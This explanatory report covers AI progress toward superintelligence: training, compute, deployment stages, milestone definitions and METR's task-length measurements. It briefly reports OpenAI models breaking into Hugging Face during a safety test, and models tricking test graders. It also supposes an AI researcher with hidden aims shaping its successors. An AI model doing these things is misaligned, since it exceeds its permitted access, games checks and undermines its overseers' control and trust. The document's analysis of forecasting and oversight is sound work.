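# AI systems approaching superintelligence: timelines, deployment and the cost of misbehaviour

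## How AI systems are developed, released and adopted

Superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it as of December 2026. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) noted. AGI is roughly a single system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some forecasters now think superintelligence could arrive within a year or two. Whether it does depends partly on how companies make AI models, and its effects will depend on how long each model takes to reach the people who could use it.

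### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is an artificial neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through several stages of training rather than by hand.

In pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next piece of text across something like the whole internet. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might come about, gives the example of a network that receives the words "Pleased to meet" and produces "you". By the end of pretraining, the network has vast knowledge and can imitate almost any kind of author, but it is not yet much of an assistant. Further training on instructions teaches it to carry out requests. Developers also train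 it to follow a written specification of how it should behave. They have no direct way to check whether the specification training worked, and mostly have to judge from the model's behaviour.

Developers next use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers were using this method to improve reasoning in every major general-purpose model by October 2025, with the most striking results where answers are easy to verify. The rise of the method roughly coincides with faster AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, began growing nearly twice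 as fast in April 2024.

Developers then test what the model can do and whether it behaves well. These tests can reveal a great deal before any customer sees the model. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened security around their most capable models, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators short of time and computing power as models get harder to measure.

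These stages are less orderly in practice. Developers often retrain a model on new data or patch its weaknesses after training has nominally finished, so the model inside a company may change slightly from one month to the next.

### What drives progress

The most visible input to AI development is computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. According to *AI 2027*, the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and for GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly seventy times as much. Developers also need experiment compute to try out ideas on smaller runs before using them in a large one.

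*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI researchers' work into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can help with all four. But a lab that writes its code ten times faster still has to wait for the experiment to run, so a shortage of compute could hold back a company with plenty of automated researchers.

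The forecasts depend heavily on whether any such shortage is close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

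Better algorithms and better data let a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as follows:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a developer triples its training compute in a year and also finds methods that need only a quarter of the compute to reach any given level of ability, its effective compute has grown twelvefold (3 × 4). With the old methods, it would have needed twelve times the compute it started with to get the same model.

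DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, illustrates how much efficiency can reduce the computing needed for training. Its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 30.8 million hours, on more powerful chips.

Nobody knows the average rate of such gains precisely, and the evidence supports little more than "several times a year". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, all of roughly three or four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The best-known estimate of about three times covers pretraining up to 2023, while the MIRI analysis covers 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and tracks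 how much compute newcomers need to reach a level of ability that others have already reached. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

The source of these gains is also unclear. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make training about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look a million times different. One explanation is that most of the improvement came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Another is that a few inventions bring larger gains the more compute a developer has. In one set of experiments Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If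 that pattern holds at the frontier, new ideas without more hardware would yield less than the historical record suggests. This is far from certain, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the extrapolation extends to 10²³.

### Three meanings of "deployment"

People use the word "deployment" for three events that may lie years apart.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Release is when customers or the public get access. Adoption is when firms, public bodies and individuals start using the released model and reorganise their work to make it useful.

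Companies normally use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Developers spend some of this time on safety tests and further adjustment. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers for *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use, their answers differed.

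A company may also hold a model back for reasons other than testing. AI researchers are its scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that does part of their work may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. In 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that some of the most capable systems would stay internal, possibly for their whole working life. However, developers also have a strong commercial reason to release models, because they need revenue to pay for their hardware.

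The best AI model in existence at any time is probably one the public cannot use. METR's study covered three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, all three were better than any model the public had seen. Their results also don't fit the view that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone leave room for that view.

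The gap between a developer's internal and public AI systems can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a developer always waits six months before releasing a system. If it starts making progress twice as fast, its internal systems will be ahead of its public ones by what used to be a year's progress. Outsiders have few ways to notice this, partly because developers can change internal systems continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that come with a product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the problem this creates for regulators.

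The delay between release and adoption has other causes. An organization has to connect the model to its own records, decide who checks the output and who answers for mistakes, and rearrange jobs around it. This can take years in a hospital or a ministry. Bengio and colleagues add that models with strong test scores do not always perform well in real applications. AI companies can adopt new models much faster because their engineers build the tools, understand them and can quickly change how they work. Chan and colleagues report that AI was already generating half of all new code at Google by early 2026. A new model may therefore affect AI research long before it affects most offices.

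### How to read a forecast

A forecast of "superintelligence by 2027" is incomplete unless the forecaster says which event they expect by then, because people use "timelines" to refer to several events that could be years apart. Zvi's list of these events includes the development of a system with certain abilities, its impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

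A careful forecast is also a spread of probabilities over many dates, and a single year can summarise that spread in more than one way. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
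| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 12% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 78% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the milestone (the mode), but gives it only a 20% chance of arriving that year. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until early 2030, which is the median. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long right tail. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could easily take decades longer than expected.

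Mixing the two up has produced misleading headlines. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, 2027 was their modal year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. By January 2026 the medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, and several newspapers compared the old mode with the new, later figures, which made the change of mind look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sets out the correction. (Both forecasters have since moved sharply in the other direction.)

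Many forecasts also apply only if companies and governments let development continue. In November 2026 the same group gave its new dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", Zvi reports. If the table above is conditional in the same way, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut the odds of arrival by the end of 2029 to 10%, the overall chance by that date is 0.7 × 49% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 37%, rather than the table's 49%. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the technology and still publish different dates because one of them expects politics to intervene. A slowdown is a real possibility. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global one, and several rival companies backed the idea, The Indian Express reports.

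### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps without help, now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can complete much longer tasks when the result is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that, as of March, the longest such tasks public models could complete half the time would take a human between a month and several years, though the limit was far lower at high reliability. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, including one that had stood for 87 years. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that on messier, real research tasks AI can handle only far shorter work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. METR found that Anthropic's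 models now improve about twice as fast as before, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this finding also rests on well-specified tests.

The questions here are when systems close to superintelligence might appear, how quickly their abilities could be put to use in offices and in science, and whether misbehaviour by such systems (action against the intentions of their developer or user) would do more harm before release or after it.

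Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive, how widely AI will be deployed and how much harm misbehaviour could do depend on one another. If AI research speeds itself up inside a few companies and superintelligence arrives in 2027, most of the economy will still be adapting to much weaker models, and the most dangerous misbehaviour would probably happen inside the developers, where the strongest systems are. If it arrives later, hospitals, banks and power grids may already depend on AI, and a fault in a released model could do damage in thousands of places at once. Evidence about adoption also helps in estimating the arrival date. If agents disappoint in ordinary offices because they handle messy, open-ended work badly, the same weakness should slow them down as AI researchers. But slow adoption need not mean slow research if the only obstacle is that firms take years to reorganise.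 A serious incident at any stage could also lead to a deliberate slowdown, which most published timelines assume won't happen.

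## What counts as superintelligence, and the milestones before it

Forecasters do not all mean the same thing by "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He meant an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It could be one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects and because they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

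This definition conveys the idea well but is hard to apply, because it is unclear how many fields count as "practically every field" or how anyone would measure wisdom. It also covers only the end of the process. An AI could take over most AI research, and so change the pace of everything that follows, while still being a poor negotiator.

### Milestones based on an employer's choice

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a series of narrower milestones, starting with the Automated Coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have an AC and lay off nobody, because engineers working with AI may still be better than either alone.

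The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone, with no human researchers, than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Like an AC, an SAR can build whatever experiment its developer wants, but it must also have research taste, which is skill at choosing the experiments worth running and learning from the results.

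An SAR could still be very bad at tax law. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence (ASI) outperforms people at the same tasks by a much larger margin.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns each milestone into a thought experiment in which someone drops the AI into the present day:

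| Milestone | What the AI must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Match the output of a company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| SAR | Show the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher, and also qualify as an AC | 1% of the company's compute for research taste |
| TED-AI | Be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Three months' preparation with a large tech company's resources; any tenth of the jobs must need no more than half of US AI compute |
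| ASI | Do those jobs at a level as far above the best human as twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | Three months' preparation with a large tech company's resources |

The "twice the gap" in the last row has a mathematical meaning, which the group spells out for AI researchers and then carries over to other work. It converts ability into standard deviations from the median, *s*, by working out how rare that ability would be among people. The AI passes when

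*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)]

Suppose the best researcher in a company is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI then has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one person in 10²⁰ would reach if ability were normally distributed. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so the group has to imagine drawing researchers from parallel Earths, and nobody could check a real system against the definition even though it is exact.

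The AC and SAR tests are easier to picture. They rest on an employer's choice, which reflects reliability, supervision and cost, factors that benchmark scores often leave out. They also focus on the work that could speed up AI development. But no company will dismiss its staff to run the test, so the result will be an estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. AI Futures Project itself cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. A company that has rebuilt its tools around AI would also suffer if it had to stop using it, even if the AI were no better than the engineers it might have hired instead. Outsiders cannot see the employer's choice, which makes the test a poor trigger for a law. The tests also leave out the social skills and general wisdom in Bostrom's definition, which are not included until the TED-AI milestone.

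The choice between an AI system and a human has already come up on a small scale, with research interns. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. His claim doesn't cover every task, and companies also hire interns to find future staff.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has set two goals that sound like the milestones above but are looser. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

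OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction plays a large part. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output.

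The second goal is not defined as exactly. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a more ambitious aim, "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). If the system does excellent research while people choose the questions, OpenAI can fairly say in March 2028 that it has met its goal, even though the system is not an SAR.

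### Rival meanings of AGI

AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term "AGI" because people define it so differently. When the group uses AGI in a chart, it means TED-AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, believes AGI already exists, but he defines it modestly, as an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is "70 to 80%" of the way to AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports both Huang's and Brockman's views.

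Even DeepMind's co-founders use the term "AGI" differently. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's distinction between minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg would test a candidate on a broad suite of tasks, then let people search for weak points for months. The search matters because developers can train a system for known tasks more easily than for tasks that testers have yet to devise.

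Demis Hassabis reserves "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive abilities humans can have. In January 2026 he added physical intelligence, the kind athletes use, according to a transcript in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). The following month he proposed what became known as the Einstein test, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *New AGI benchmark* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that a system that passed would count as AGI.

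The Einstein test targets an ability that proofs of famous theorems do not show. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises, but could not have come up with them. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, so spotting patterns would not have been enough. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. As of July, they had no example of an AI producing a new framework. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, which physicists are still debating, according to Inc. Russia. This may count as a new framework, but a physicist was involved throughout, and the Einstein test is meant for an AI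 working alone.

Elon Musk objects that the Einstein test is a test for superintelligence because hardly any human could pass it, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Hassabis's answer is that Einstein had a human brain, and AGI should cover whatever such a brain can do. A bigger problem is that passing would show too little. A system could derive general relativity and still lack continual learning, memory and consistency, all of which Hassabis has said current systems lack, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

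Failure would be hard to interpret too, because so little old text survives. The developers of talkie, a language model that knows nothing after 1930, estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of historical text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that this would be enough for a model on a par with GPT-3.5, which is years behind the frontier. If a 1911 model failed, the cause might be that it had even less text to learn from. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a broader version in which an AI has to rediscover any of several known breakthroughs. The result would then depend less on one episode in physics, but the shortage of text would remain.

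### Hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly on systems that are strong in some ways and weak in others.

Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician in November 2026. An AI that can do this but handles open-ended office work unreliably is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, nor a TED-AI. It isn't even a minimal AGI, because most people can do ordinary office work. It could still be an AC or an SAR, since neither definition requires skill at office work. Hassabis would give the proof little weight, having argued in January that thinking of a great conjecture is much harder than solving one. But Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% amid that month's run of scientific results. The proof can be evidence that the remaining weaknesses will soon disappear, without being an example of the abilities in Legg's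 definition.

A very large team of narrow agents is harder to classify. Bostrom allows a network of computers but excludes companies, so the answer depends on whether the team behaves more like one mind or a bureaucracy. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's later work, gives the example of a shop that reacts to a thief as quickly as an individual would, but only because its managers set up the procedures long before. Agents that exchange thousands of messages a second might not need procedures set up in advance. A team counts as an AC or an SAR if it does the work within the compute limit, regardless of whether it behaves like one mind. Something in the team still has to choose the research directions, though, and a thousand excellent specialists may not have good research taste as a group. Huang put the odds of 100,000 of today's agents building Nvidia at 0%.

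A system might match every expert but cost ten times as much. Bostrom's definition doesn't include price. The TED-AI test limits total compute, so the system might pass while losing money on every job. But if it needed a fifth of a company's compute to do the research, it would not be an SAR, and the "more general" TED-AI milestone would have arrived before the narrower one. Such a system would barely affect ordinary employment at first, but a government or a drug company might pay for a few copies. The high price may not last long. If efficiency triples every year, which is near the low end of estimates for recent algorithmic progress, a tenfold cost disadvantage disappears in about two years.

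### One future, several dates

Suppose AI development goes as follows. The years are invented.

| Year | Event | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A developer would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI | AC |
| 2028 | The developer's AI outdoes the world's best researchers at AI research | SAR |
| 2029 | After months of trying, nobody can find an ordinary mental task that AI does worse than a typical person | Legg's minimal AGI |
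| 2031 | AI overtakes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | TED-AI |
| 2032 | AI is much better than the best humans at those tasks | ASI |
| 2034 | Robots match the physical skill of athletes | AGI as Hassabis described it in January 2026 |
| 2038 | The effect on the world equals that of the Industrial Revolution | Transformative AI |

Four people who expect exactly this could give the arrival of AGI as 2029, 2031, 2034 or, with Huang, some time before 2027. On the January definition, AGI even comes after superintelligence, because athletic skill is not a cognitive task. Altman's yardstick for superintelligence, better work than the chief executives of many companies and better research than the best scientists, could put that milestone in 2031 rather than 2032. (The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) quotes it.)

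Some forecasters disagree about timing even when they agree on a definition. Marcus accepts Hassabis's January definition but rejects the earlier of Hassabis's dates. Other forecasts are too inconsistent to compare. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures Project discusses, the median year for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, while the median for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Machines that are better at every task could presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

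### Abilities and consequences

"Transformative AI", in the last row of the table, is the term in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Unlike the other milestones, it depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on the AI. The News International reports that Hassabis expects the consequences of AGI to unfold over about a decade, which would be ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution.

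Loss of control is also a consequence, but it could come early. On Zvi's list, the point of no return comes before AI systems are visibly in charge, and people might pass it without noticing. If an SAR with hidden aims designs its successors, the decisive mistake could come years before any large economic effect and before anyone has built a superintelligence.

Forecasters are not always clear about what they mean by loss of control, and a forecast of one kind is not evidence for another. When Lifland said he feared that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months, one reader asked whether that meant AI systems would resist being switched off. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence.

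### Whether the milestones arrive close together

If the gaps between milestones are only months, the choice of definition hardly affects the date. In *AI 2027*, the coder, the researcher and superintelligence all arrive within months of each other because each AI helps build the next. Zvi similarly argues that an SAR would quickly lead to a TED-AI.

In AI Futures Project's own later modelling, this is far from certain. Some of its simulations go from SAR to ASI in months, while in others progress stalls until more compute arrives. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. The time this takes in the model depends on guesses about research taste. When Lifland took Kokotajlo's settings and lowered only the speed at which AI's research taste improves, the time from AC to ASI rose from 1 year to 1.75, AI Futures Project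 reports. The group's forecasts became much more aggressive in November 2026, but Lifland and colleagues still gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while all of them expected an SAR in 2027. Legg allows three to six years just between minimal and full AGI.

The case for a short gap is stronger between AC and SAR than between SAR and TED-AI. Coding and research taste are both part of AI research, where a developer can learn from its own experiments. TED-AI also has to master medicine, law and thousands of other occupations, and AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". If the obstacle is the lack of a better learning method, an SAR might find one in weeks, but better research will help less if the missing knowledge exists only in the heads and files of people who do those jobs, because someone will have to collect it.

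## Measuring AI progress by the length of tasks

Nobody can yet run the tests for an AC or an SAR, so forecasters measure something in today's models and project it forwards. Exam scores are a poor choice because models eventually get close to the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and newer models all score just below that.

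Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed a scale with no fixed upper limit. They rate a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that take people anything from a second to more than a day. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark all of them. One of the shortest is a question about the syntax of a programming language. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a tool for testing share-trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

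METR then hires people with relevant expertise to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Successful attempts of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five.

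According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff next connect the AI model to suitable tools, fix spurious failures on a small practice set, and run the model six times on each task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the work.

The success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. One way to write it is

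P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*₅₀)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the fall. When *t* equals *H*₅₀, the formula gives one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*H*₈₀ = *H*₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was close to this ratio in spring 2026, with an 80% horizon of roughly 4 hours and a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours.

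A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with the mixed group.

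### From seven months to four

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on those that take more than about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

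That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because recent growth has been faster. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. METR (2026) compared the doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where it calculated them:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
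|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using the original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both task suites show faster growth in the later years. The speed-up is larger in the new suite because its tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had added 73 tasks and revised another 53, so more than half of the new suite was new or altered. The measured pace of growth since 2023 rose by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same.

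Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, the main results are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

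### Projecting the trend to a working month

If the trend continues, the time until the horizon reaches some target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 12), or 3.8, doublings. That would take about 27 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 15 months if each takes four. The result changes a great deal if the calculation starts from either end of the confidence interval instead of from 12 hours.

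| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at seven months each | Date at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The dates span two and a half years, and uncertainty about the starting point contributes more to that range than uncertainty about the pace. The earliest date was wrong, since GPT-6 Astra came out in September with a horizon of about one week rather than one month. The middle row's estimate for doubling every four months has been fairly accurate so far. It implies a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, by September, whereas doubling every seven months implies only 24 hours. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

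A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of month-long tasks. If β stays near 1, an 80% horizon of a month comes two doublings later, or another 8 to 14 months.

METR argues, reasonably, that such dates can be roughly right even when the measurements are far off. Suppose the time recorded for a human to do each task is ten times too long. The true horizon is then a tenth of the published one, but it doubles just as fast, so the AI reaches any target log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings later. That is a delay of 23 months at the old pace and 13 at the new one. The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task, because the doubling time would also be wrong.

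### What a straight line on a capabilities index means

The time horizon covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, but it cannot simply average them, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI instead borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability *A*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*, and searches for the values that best fit all the known scores:

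expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a *k* of 0.2, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Five more index points raise the expected score to 73%, another five to 88%, and five more to 95%. As the raw score flattens out, equal gains on the index add less and less to it, and harder benchmarks become more useful for measuring progress.

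A straight line on the index therefore does not mean that raw scores rise by the same number of percentage points each year. It means that the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, multiply by the same factor each year on any given benchmark. For tasks sorted by human time, this fits with an exponentially growing horizon. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb, these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's own recent figures. (Anthropic has its own index, the AECI,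 which sped up in late 2025.)

The agreement between the two measures is weaker support than it looks, partly because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested. Both measures are also weighted towards similar work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning.

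Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark may be trivial or may be what finally makes an agent useful. If Lewis is right, an index can rank two models without showing how much better one is, and claims that AI is "accelerating" are claims about a particular scale. This applies less to the time horizon, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the benchmark, though going from one-hour to two-hour tasks need not be as hard as going from one-month to two-month tasks.

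### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure an AI's horizon well only if it has tasks the AI fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about its upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

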